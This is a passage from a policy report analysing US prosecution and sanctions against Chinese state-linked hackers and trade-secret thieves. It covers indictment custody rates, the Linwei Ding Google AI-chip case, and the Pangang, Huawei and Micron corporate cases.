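Zhang Yu, who faces the same indictment, is still free. NDTV reported in July 2025 that he was believed to be in China. *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese 'Hafnium' hacker* (Greig, 2026) reports that the State Department offered the reward in October 2026 for information on his whereabouts, and identifies him as the director of another Shanghai technology company. Xu's arrest made Zhang much harder to catch, because the Justice Department unsealed the indictment naming both men, and Zhang would probably have heard about a colleague's arrest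 anyway.

### Su Bin and Yanjun Xu

Two earlier arrests led to convictions. Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman living in Canada, worked between 2008 and 2014 with two hackers in China who broke into Boeing and other defence contractors. He told them whose accounts to attack and which files to take, and he translated some of what they stole, including data on the C-17 military transport plane.

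Canadian police arrested Su in June 2014, a few weeks after the United States charged the officers of Unit 61398. He fought extradition for more than a year before agreeing to go. In March 2016 he pleaded guilty in California, and that July a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. The sentence was light for helping to steal military designs. Because Su admitted the conspiracy, his case is one of the few in which a court record confirms the prosecutors' account of hacking for China.

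Yanjun Xu, whose case is separate from Xu Zewei's, was an MSS officer in Jiangsu province. He recruited engineers from foreign aviation companies by inviting them to give paid talks in China. One of them worked for GE Aviation in Ohio. After he returned from a talk in Nanjing in 2017, the FBI found out about the trip and persuaded him to cooperate. Agents guided him as he kept writing to Xu and offered material on jet engine parts. Xu asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop and arranged to meet him in Belgium, where police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018.

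Belgium extradited Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, to the United States in October 2018. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him in 2021 of economic espionage and trade secret charges, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in November 2022. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies writes that the United States has convicted only one extradited Chinese intelligence officer "on hacking charges". That is presumably Xu, but he was not convicted of hacking. His case shows that the FBI can sometimes give an officer a professional reason to travel rather than wait for him to take a holiday abroad, though this works better on officers who recruit people in person than on hackers.

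He served about a third of the sentence, counting from his arrest. In November 2024 President Biden granted him clemency, and he returned to China in a prisoner exchange. The exchange also freed Ji Chaoqun, a former student in Chicago whom a US court had convicted of working for the same MSS bureau. In return, China released three Americans: Mark Swidan, Kai Li and John Leung.

Through the exchange, the United States got three of its citizens back, which it could not have done had it only indicted Yanjun Xu. But his punishment ended more than a decade early, and other intelligence officers could reasonably conclude that Beijing will bargain for them. Beijing might not do as much for a contractor, who knows less and whom the government denies employing. The prospect of an exchange may therefore weaken deterrence most for intelligence officers. It also gives China a reason to detain foreigners,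 as it did after Su's arrest.

### How many have reached US custody

A custody rate, the share of publicly charged defendants who have come into US custody, depends a great deal on whom one counts. The tally below follows these rules:

- It covers charges made public from May 2014 to July 2025. Stopping there gives everyone on the list more than a year in which to be caught.
- It counts named Chinese nationals accused of breaking into computers or helping others to do so. This leaves out unnamed defendants and the two Malaysians arrested in the APT41 case.
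- US officials or security researchers must have linked the hacking or the tools to the Chinese state, even if the indictment does not.
- A defendant counts as in custody after reaching US hands, even if the United States later released them.
- People charged only with other crimes do not count. This excludes Yanjun Xu, and also Zheng Zhao, whom the Netherlands extradited in 2026 over scam centres in Cambodia, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Extradited for Alleged Role in Multimillion-Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam* (2026).

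| Charges made public | Case | Chinese nationals charged | Reached US custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | PLA Unit 61398 | 5 | 0 |
| July 2014 | Su Bin | 1 | 1 |
| August 2017 | Yu Pingan, a malware seller | 1 | 1 |
| November 2017 | Boyusec | 3 | 0 |
| October 2018 | MSS officers in Jiangsu, with hackers and company insiders | 10 | 0 |
| December 2018 | APT10 | 2 | 0 |
| May 2019 | Breach of Anthem, a health insurer | 1 | 0 |
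| February 2020 | Equifax | 4 | 0 |
| July 2020 | Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, contractors accused of seeking COVID-19 research | 2 | 0 |
| September 2020 | APT41 | 5 | 0 |
| July 2021 | APT40, run by the MSS in Hainan | 4 | 0 |
| March 2024 | APT31, run by the MSS in Hubei | 7 | 0 |
| December 2024 | Guan Tianfeng, accused of attacking firewalls | 1 | 0 |
| March 2025 | i-Soon and APT27 | 12 | 0 |
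| July 2025 | Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **60** | **3** |

The custody rate is 3 out of 60, or 5%, close to the 6% that Hinck and Maurer found for defendants from all countries. The FBI arrested Yu Pingan, the least familiar of the three, in 2017 when he flew to Los Angeles for a conference. He pleaded guilty to supplying malware to hackers who attacked American companies, and a judge sentenced him to the roughly 18 months he had already served. Researchers had found the same rare malware in the breach of the US government's personnel office, but prosecutors did not charge him over that breach.

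Other reasonable counting rules change the rate slightly. Excluding the Yu, Boyusec and Anthem cases, in which prosecutors did not allege a state role, makes it 2 out of 55, or 3.6%. Adding Yanjun Xu to the full list makes it 4 out of 61, or 6.6%. With so few arrests, one more would change the rate more than most disputes over definitions would.

### What 5% means for a particular hacker

The average combines two separate chances:

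custody rate = share of defendants who enter a country that would arrest them × chance that those travellers end up in US custody

If one defendant in ten travelled to a third country where they could be arrested, a 5% custody rate would mean that half of those travellers were caught. The one in ten is only an illustration, because only the Chinese authorities are likely to know the real number. But the chance of arrest for those who travel must be higher than 5% unless every defendant travels, and people who know they face US charges have an obvious reason not to. Leatherman's warning that protection inside China "does not extend the moment you cross a border" is aimed at defendants who travel, whose risk the 5% average understates.

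The overall arrest rate of 5% overstates the risk for serving officers who stay in China. Prosecutors described 16 of the 60 defendants as officers of the PLA, the MSS or the police, and none of the 16 has reached US custody. The three people arrested were all among the other 44, about 7% of that group. An officer who never leaves China faces almost no risk of arrest, at least while the Chinese government wants to protect them. Yanjun Xu is the exception among officers because his work took him abroad.

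Sealed charges also distort the figure. The 60 defendants do not include anyone whose charges are still secret, including those who will later be arrested while traveling. Nobody outside the US government can therefore calculate how often sealed charges lead to an arrest. A hacker who has heard nothing from the Justice Department cannot tell whether he has been secretly charged.

All three people who reached custody were arrested before the United States published the charges against them, as was Yanjun Xu. None of the 57 defendants whom prosecutors named while they were still free is publicly known to have reached US custody since. Publicity may not be the whole cause, because prosecutors probably unseal a case when they have little hope of an arrest. Even so, naming a defendant for attribution probably reduces the chance of an arrest.

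## Prosecuting insiders: the Google TPU case

Prosecutors rarely have to choose between publicity and an arrest when the suspect lives in California. US authorities can usually arrest an employee who steals from an American company on an ordinary warrant, without China's agreement. They can also gather evidence without it, because the employer has records of the files the employee opened and a judge can authorise a search of the employee's home, phone and email.

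One case over stolen turbine designs shows the difference. A US grand jury charged Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric in New York State, and his nephew Zhaoxi Zhang, who lived in China. A jury convicted Zheng in 2022. Zhang was still a fugitive when the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction in *United States v. Zheng* in 2024.

The main test of this approach for AI is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers.

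### What Ding took and how

Ding, a Chinese citizen also known as Leon, moved to California at 23 and worked for two chip design companies before joining Google in 2019. He wrote software to help graphics processing units (GPUs) run AI work efficiently. Google buys its GPUs from another company, but it also designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and uses them to train its Gemini models.

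Training a large model takes thousands of chips, and it is hard to make them work together as one machine. Much of what Ding copied dealt with that problem. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the trade secrets into seven categories, none of which is model weights. They include the internal specifications of the TPU, the design of the machines that hold the chips, the software that divides work among them, and a custom network card for moving data quickly.

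Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. According to The Wire China, a Google security employee testified that this removed details, such as authors' names and folder locations, that the company's monitoring software used to spot confidential files. Ding uploaded 129 files on 21 May 2022 and had uploaded nearly 600 by the end of that summer.

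Reports of the total differ because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files alleged in the first indictment, in March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Confidential files alleged in the second indictment, in February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything prosecutors said at trial that he had transferred |
| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The part that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |

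Only the last row matters for the verdict. It is also the source of the figure of "more than two thousand pages" in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

### Rongshu and Zhisuan

Ding had been looking for a job in China since 2020, mostly without success. In May 2022, the month of his first upload, he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing startup called Rongshu. In June, Yuan offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. In August, Yuan asked Ding to brief Rongshu's staff on Google's internal library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that a former employee's knowledge was not, so he evidently knew that he was taking confidential documents.

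Ding spent the following winter in China helping Rongshu look for investors, without telling Google about the company. Several large funds turned the project down in April 2023, and he resigned from Rongshu that month.

He then started his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for running thousands of AI chips as a single supercomputer. MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup incubator, accepted him after he gave as a reference a Google vice president he had never met. Prosecutors said that he had set up an email account in the executive's name, and that he downloaded a voice-changing program the day before MiraclePlus was due to call.

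On 24 November 2023 Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. A company document he circulated a few days later mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

By then he was also approaching Chinese state bodies. In early November he reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan in his startup, and would add computing power and project support if the founder of MiraclePlus took part. He met officials from a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing. In December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

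### A day before the flight

Google's security staff noticed in early December 2023 that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. An investigator questioned him by video call on 8 December. Ding was in China, while an intern scanned his badge at the California office to make it look as if he was at work. He denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential files. The investigator closed the case.

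Google had a system meant to raise an alarm when an employee's badge and laptop were in different places, but the company failed to flag the mismatch. Within three weeks of signing the statement, Ding had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January and resigned.

On about 29 December, Google learned of the Beijing presentation from someone outside the company, whose identity is not public. It cut off Ding's access, searched its logs and found the earlier uploads. On 5 January 2024 it referred the case to the FBI. The next morning, the day before Ding's flight, agents broke down his door and took his passport. A week later they searched his cloud accounts under a second warrant.

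An insider is therefore easy to arrest only until they leave the United States. If the tip had come ten days later, Ding would probably have been in Beijing, and the United States could have done little more than publish an indictment. Because he was still in California, investigators got his copies of the files and his WeChat messages with Yuan, which covered much of the Chinese side of the case. Investigators can also come close to recovering what an insider stole, which is almost impossible when the only copies are in China. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone.

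US law also protects suspects in the United States. After the search, two FBI agents drove Ding away and interviewed him without reading him his rights, so the judge excluded the interview from the trial.

### From four counts to fourteen

US authorities arrested Ding in Newark, California, on 6 March 2024. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the first indictment had four counts of theft of trade secrets. The second, in February 2025, had seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of trade secret.

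Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts because no government had sponsored the theft and he had disclosed nothing to one. Chhabria refused. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* quotes him as ruling that the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, only that the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A company memo about selling services to public universities and city governments was enough to let the charges go to trial. But even then, Chhabria thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government rather than take an opportunity it offered him.

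The trial began in January 2026. Prosecutors compared the dates of Ding's uploads with the dates of his work on the startups and argued that he copied more Google documents whenever investors in China wanted more technical detail (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* describes the timeline). The prosecution's experts testified that the files would let him skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years.

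The defence said the documents were personal notes, not trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents. That may well be true, but a trade secret can be valuable even if it isn't enough to rebuild the whole system.

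On 29 January, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage and said Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government".

### Why the judge overturned the espionage verdicts

A judge can set aside a guilty verdict if no reasonable juror could have reached it on the evidence. On 29 June Chhabria upheld the seven theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese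 government.

Chhabria had explained his doubts at hearings in May and June. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. When committing the theft, the thief must already intend or know that it will benefit a foreign state.
2. Ding uploaded the files between May 2022 and April 2023. Once they were in his account, the theft was complete.
3. The evidence that he was seeking partners in the Chinese state came from the autumn of 2023.
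4. To convict, jurors therefore had to infer what Ding wanted in April from what he did about six months later. In Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, Chhabria calls this "too great a leap".
5. The only other possibility was that Ding committed a new theft in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer and was already dealing with state bodies. Chhabria doubted that moving files he had already stolen could count as stealing them again.

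Prosecutors contested the last two steps. They argued that the uploads and the download were different means of committing the same crime, with the same secrets and goal. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports Chhabria's reply that they had never told the jury the download was a theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences" at trial.

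The fifth step is the most open to challenge. The economic espionage law also forbids unauthorised downloading and possessing a trade secret that one knows to be stolen, and prosecutors cited both provisions in the indictment. The jury might have had a much easier question to answer if the case had been built around what Ding possessed and planned in December 2023. However, a court would first have to decide whether the ban on possession applies to the original thief as well as to someone who receives the files.

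The fourth step is harder to fault. Prosecutors said Ding was planning to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. They pointed out that his investor presentations cited national policies promoting AI, and that he boasted of his state contacts once he had them. The defence said he wanted a better career, and that state bodies were just possible investors and customers who came along later. The defence's account of the theft is weak, since people taking innocent notes don't usually fake a referee or sign a false statement, but its account of the state link is more convincing. Private funds had rejected Ding's project in April 2023, which would explain why a founder with no earlier interest in serving the government went looking for state money that autumn.

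Chhabria's view of Ding's abilities may also have helped Ding. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" from the ruling. Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude, as well as timing, can undermine proof of intent. Someone who improvises this much is less likely to have planned eighteen months ahead to benefit the Chinese state.

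Judge Chhabria also had misgivings about why prosecutors brought the case. At a hearing in April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that they would not have brought it if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Similar complaints had been made about an earlier Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage. That programme, which the Biden administration ended in 2022, led to a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. But in June 2026 Chhabria rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off Ding's jury.

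### How Zheng's case differed

In August 2024, the Second Circuit had upheld Zheng's conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage. The two courts agreed on the law. Zheng also argued that the government had to prove a foreign state's involvement, but the court said that only the defendant's own state of mind matters. It added that the intended benefit could be strategic or reputational as well as economic.

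The evidence against Zheng was different because it showed that he was already seeking state support when he took General Electric's designs, so jurors did not have to reason backwards from later events. He and his nephew set up companies in China to make turbine seals. By March 2016 they were exchanging messages about visits from a governor and a local Communist Party secretary, and that August the nephew reported that a provincial committee had approved an investment they had applied for. The file transfers described at the trial began in June 2017. Zheng encrypted the company's files, hid some inside ordinary pictures, including one of a sunrise, and emailed them to himself. He sent others to his nephew in China.

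Prosecutors also had an easier charge to prove against Zheng, conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Because a conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, they had to show only that Zheng and his partner reasonably believed the files were trade secrets, not that they really were. This mattered because the jury acquitted Zheng on two of the four counts of economic espionage itself and could not agree on the other two. Ding faced no conspiracy count.

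Prosecutors should therefore look for dated evidence of contact with the state before or during the theft. This evidence will often be hard to find in AI cases, because an engineer may copy files first and look for backers afterwards. In China, those backers may well include a state-owned company or a city government. The more serious charge then depends on when the thief contacted them, although the harm to the American company may be the same.

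The acquittal is also a reason for some caution about allegations of state involvement in other indictments that no court will test. Investigators had Ding's laptop, email and private messages, and prosecutors still could not prove the link to the Chinese government. There is less reason for caution about the Unit 61398 indictment, because prosecutors accused the officers of hacking as part of their jobs and so had less need to infer what they intended.

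### Twelve months less a day

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports disagree on the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500 and attributes the figure to the judge. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000 and draws on a Reuters report. One figure probably has a misplaced zero, and Miller's is slightly better supported because it is less second-hand. Both sums are far below the maximum of $250,000 per count.

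The argument over the prison term was mostly about the size of the financial loss. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, which judges need not follow, the recommended term for theft rises steeply with the loss caused or intended. Zheng's offence level started at 6, and an intended loss of about $1.06 million added 14 levels. His use of sophisticated methods added two more, and the intended benefit to a foreign government added four. The resulting range was 63 to 78 months, but the judge sentenced him to only 24.

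Ding's lawyers argued that his sentencing range was zero to six months, since Google had lost nothing and prosecutors could not show that he meant to cause a financial loss. They asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). The government had argued a theory of intended loss, so prosecutors evidently wanted the sentence to reflect the harm Ding had planned. Chhabria had earlier found that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his company going, which did not help the government's theory. These findings probably explain much of the leniency, although the term was still about twice the top of the defence's proposed range.

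Immigration law may explain why the term is one day short of a year. A theft sentence of a year or more can count as an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation much harder to fight.

The case is not over. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding was appealing by October, when the State Department sanctioned his business network. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors can also appeal such an acquittal. If they won, an appeals court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial.

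### Sentences in similar cases

The closest earlier case over AI technology did not involve China. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google and became an Uber executive, pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car programme, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Two other cases involve related technologies. The Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* describes engineer Chenguang Gong's theft of missile detection designs. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* covers a conspiracy to steal semiconductor design data in Arizona.

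| Defendant | Technology | Convicted of | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | AI chips and supercomputers | Theft of trade secrets | 12 months less a day |
| Anthony Levandowski | Self-driving cars | Theft of trade secrets | 18 months, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it |
| Xiaoqing Zheng | Turbines | Conspiracy to commit economic espionage | 24 months |
| Chenguang Gong | Missile detection | Theft of trade secrets | 46 months |
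| Israeli citizen in Arizona | Semiconductor design | Conspiracy | Time already served |

Ding's sentence is at the low end but not far out of line. Gong received nearly four years for theft of trade secrets alone, and each of the seven theft counts against Ding still carried up to ten years, so losing the espionage counts did not force Chhabria to be lenient.

### What a year in prison deters

Even a short sentence is a bigger threat to an insider than a long one is to a hacker in Chengdu. If companies caught half of all insider thieves before they left the country, and each one caught served a year, a thief's expected prison time would be six months. That is about four times the estimate for an employee of the hacking contractor i-Soon, even though that estimate assumed the maximum sentence. The one-half is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many thefts companies miss.

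However, the possible gains are large. MiraclePlus's standard terms were $300,000 for 7% of a company, which would value Zhisuan at about $4.3 million on paper. An engineer with a better product might reasonably think the gains were worth risking a year in prison.

Besides facing prison, Ding lost a job at Google, spent more than two years as a defendant and may lose the right to live in the United States. These consequences should matter a great deal to someone who wants to stay in California with their family, but much less to someone who is about to move to China for good, as Ding was, and who may expect to be gone before anyone notices the theft.

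The main deterrent for an insider is the chance of getting caught in time, which depends more on employers than on judges. Google's software was recording about six million uploads and downloads a day, and Ding's went unnoticed for a year and a half. Google found most of them only because he had advertised his company on stage in Beijing, which a more discreet thief would not have done.

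## Punishing companies that benefit from stolen secrets

The FBI cannot arrest an engineer who has taken stolen files to Beijing, but the company that uses them may still want foreign customers, bank loans or machinery. Prosecutors can put such a company on trial, or the US government can restrict its business without a trial.

### How a foreign company comes to trial

A company can stand trial through its lawyers, so no employee has to appear as a defendant. American law holds a company criminally responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit.

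Starting the case used to be the harder part. Police cannot arrest a company, so the court issues a summons. Until 2016, Rule 4 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure required prosecutors to deliver the summons to an officer or agent and mail a copy to an address in the United States. In a letter asking for a change to the rule, the U.S. Department of Justice (2012) described a pollution case against Johnson Matthey, a British company. Prosecutors had couriered the summons to its legal department in London, but the court threw it out because the company had no American address.

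A rule change on 1 December 2016 lets prosecutors summon a foreign organisation through its own country's authorities or by "any other means that gives notice", according to U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*. They do not need a judge to approve the method beforehand.

If a company ignores the summons, the judge may take any action that US law authorises, but the rule does not list those actions. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules*, Judge Raggi (2015) acknowledged that the government might be unable to prosecute foreign companies that did not respond, but expected companies to appear if they had something to lose, such as property or government contracts. The amendment therefore gives prosecutors the most leverage over companies that already do business with the United States.

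### Pangang

The case behind the amendment concerned titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, plastic and paper. China had wanted a cleaner way to make it since the 1990s, but the American chemical company DuPont would not sell or license its process. Prosecutors alleged that Walter Liew, an engineer in California, recruited DuPont employees to obtain the process and supplied it to the Pangang Group, a state-owned company in Sichuan, under contracts worth about $28 million. Liew received a 15-year sentence in 2014.

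Prosecutors charged Pangang and three subsidiaries with economic espionage in 2012. It was the first such case against a company owned by the Chinese government, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Prosecutors delivered the summonses to a Pangang affiliate in New Jersey. Pangang's lawyers appeared in court solely to argue that the delivery was invalid, and the judge agreed. US officials also asked the Chinese authorities to serve the summonses. China refused, and it refused again after the rule on service changed.

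Under the new rule, prosecutors emailed the summonses to Pangang's American lawyers at Quinn Emanuel. The lawyers replied that they had no authority to accept them, but later admitted telling their client that the documents had arrived. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in 2018 that this was sufficient notice. According to Quinn Emanuel (2026), the litigation over the summonses alone lasted six years.

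Pangang next claimed sovereign immunity, which protects states from each other's courts. Prosecutors had described Pangang as an "instrumentality" of the Chinese state when they charged it with economic espionage, and Pangang argued that an instrumentality should share the state's immunity.

The courts rejected this twice:

- **In 2021** the Ninth Circuit held that the word has a narrower meaning in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act than in the economic espionage law. The immunity law requires a state to own most of the shares directly, unless the company is an organ of the state, and Pangang had not shown that China did.
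- **In 2025** it considered common law, the rules that judges have built up from past cases. The Supreme Court had ruled in the meantime, in a case about a Turkish state bank, that the immunity statute does not cover criminal prosecutions at all. Judge Collins (2025), in *USA v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd*, wrote that a company must first show that it does work comparable to a government agency's. Pangang had not.

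The second ruling drew on cases from the early twentieth century. Judges in those cases reasoned that a company is legally separate from its shareholders, that suing it does not insult the state behind it, and that immunity would give it an unfair advantage over private competitors. Collins contrasted those companies with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which a court excused in 1952 from a grand jury's demand for documents because the British government had created it to fuel the navy.

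In an earlier civil case, the Ninth Circuit described using secret agents to gather foreign intelligence as something only governments do. A contractor hacking on the MSS's orders might therefore have a better claim to immunity than a pigment maker, although it would still have to show that it works like a state agency. Few contractors are likely to make this claim, because they would have to admit working for Chinese intelligence.

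After winning all these arguments, prosecutors dismissed the charges on 13 July 2026, six days after the trial opened. The dismissal was "with prejudice", which means they can't bring the charges again. They gave no reason. They had disclosed FBI interview notes late, after saying that no such notes existed. In Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), the lawyer David Ryan calls this a significant "unforced error" but doubts that it explains the dismissal, since agents' formal reports usually contain the substance of their rough notes. Sidley points to the difficulty of proving decades-old conduct that crossed borders.

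The rulings on summonses and immunity still stand and will help prosecutors in later cases. But the company that allegedly paid the man in California received no penalty, although he was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

### Huawei

Four months later a jury in Brooklyn convicted a much larger company, Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment. The United States had announced charges against Huawei in early 2019 and later added allegations of technology theft. The trial began in September 2026 and lasted more than two months.

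*Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) reports several thefts described by prosecutors, none of which required hacking. Huawei allegedly sold routers containing source code copied from Cisco. Someone working for Huawei slipped into a competitor's booth at a Chicago trade show to photograph the circuits inside a device. Another worker removed a robotic arm from a laboratory so that it could be photographed and measured. *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026) identifies the arm as part of a T-Mobile testing robot.

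The rest of the case concerned Huawei's business in countries under US sanctions, including Iran and North Korea, and its alleged lies to banks and officials to hide that business.

On 24 November the jury found Huawei guilty on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets, bank fraud and wire fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026) reports that three subsidiaries were also convicted. Jurors acquitted Huawei of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, which accused it of operating as a criminal enterprise.

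No individual stood trial, but an earlier arrest seems to have helped the prosecutors. Law360's *Feds' NY RICO Case Against Huawei Packs A Punch, Jury Told* reports that they relied in their opening on a top executive's deal with the government. This was presumably the 2021 agreement with Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer, whom Canadian police had arrested in 2018 on a US warrant. She went home and the United States dropped her case, but under the deal she had accepted a written account of what she told the bank HSBC about Iran.

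Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, said the company would appeal. He argued that the government had presented isolated misconduct by a few of Huawei's more than 200,000 employees as a conspiracy, and that much of the supposedly secret material was already public. The Cisco code had turned up more than two decades ago, and Huawei had recalled the routers it had sold in the United States. In a statement quoted in Inquisitr's *Jury clears Huawei of racketeering but convicts it of bank fraud* (2026), Huawei said the racketeering acquittal "confirms that these allegations lack factual basis". That could be true only of the racketeering allegation, because the same jurors convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets. Chinese officials accused the United States of "economic bullying".

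Prosecutors did not charge Huawei with economic espionage, so the jury did not have to decide whether the thefts were meant to benefit the Chinese government. This made the case easier to prove than Pangang's, but the verdict does not establish whether the state directed the thefts.

The judge is due to sentence Huawei on 14 September 2027 (Faisal 2026, *US Jury Convicts Huawei of Trade-Secret Theft and Bank Fraud*). The penalty could be billions of dollars. Huawei could probably pay, since its annual revenue is more than $100 billion, but the US may have difficulty collecting the money if Huawei refuses. US authorities can seize property in the United States, but courts elsewhere rarely enforce another country's criminal fines.

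### The Micron case

In 2018 prosecutors accused United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker, and Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese company with state backing, of conspiring to steal memory chip designs from the American manufacturer Micron. UMC had hired engineers from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary and was developing memory technology for Fujian Jinhua.

UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in October 2020, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecutors. In return, the prosecutors dropped the more serious charges, including economic espionage. UMC had American customers and shares listed in New York, so a long fight with the US government could have cost it far more than the fine.

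Jinhua went to trial without a jury, and a federal judge acquitted it in February 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges* calls the outcome a "remarkably cool spot" in the trade war.

By the time it was acquitted, Jinhua had already suffered most of the harm a conviction could have done. Days before the Justice Department announced the charges, the Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List, which bars anyone from supplying listed foreign organisations with specified American goods or technology without a licence. Jinhua could not equip a memory chip factory without American machines. The suppliers withdrew their engineers, UMC suspended the joint project, and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled. The acquittal, more than five years later, could not restore Jinhua's place in the market and did not automatically remove the company from the list.

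The Commerce Department said it listed Jinhua because the company's chips, probably based on American technology, would threaten American companies that supplied the military. That concern could be valid even if prosecutors failed to prove a crime, so officials could argue that the listing was not a punishment for theft. But the distinction made little difference to Jinhua, because the government had accused it of theft and shut down its main business in the same week.

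### A sanctions law for stolen trade secrets

Congress created a more specific penalty in the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on 5 January 2023. It requires the president to report to Congress at least once a year, naming any foreign person or company that falls into one of these groups:

- those that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets
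- those that gave the theft significant financial, material or technological support
- entities that belong to, or act for, anyone in the first two groups
- chief executives and board members of companies in the first two groups.

The president must also find that the theft is reasonably likely to cause, or has materially contributed to, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. The theft must have happened after the Act became law.

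For a company on the list, the president must choose at least five of 12 sanctions. The most severe is a freeze on all property within US jurisdiction. The others include:

- adding the company to the Entity List
- barring American banks from lending it more than $10 million a year
- opposing loans to it from bodies such as the World Bank
- excluding it from US government contracts
- blocking its foreign exchange and banking transactions in the United States
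- forbidding Americans to invest in it
- keeping its senior officers out of the country.

Individuals face a property freeze and a visa ban. The president can waive any of this in the national interest.

The Act's mandatory wording applies only to those whom the president chooses to identify, and for three years no president identified anyone. In February 2026 the State Department made the first listing. It named Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys and resells hacking tools, along with its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, had already pleaded guilty to stealing eight such tools from his employer and selling them to a Russian broker.

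In October 2026 the State Department listed Linwei Ding's startup, Zhisuan, and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, the incubator that had accepted it. The espionage charges against Ding had failed because prosecutors could not prove that he intended to help a foreign state. The Act does not require that intent, so a company can be listed for benefiting from a theft committed only for personal gain.

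The dates are more awkward for the government because Ding took many of the files in 2022, before the Act existed. The listing therefore has to rest on files he took in 2023, or on his download that December, which the judge doubted was a new theft.

### When the penalties hurt

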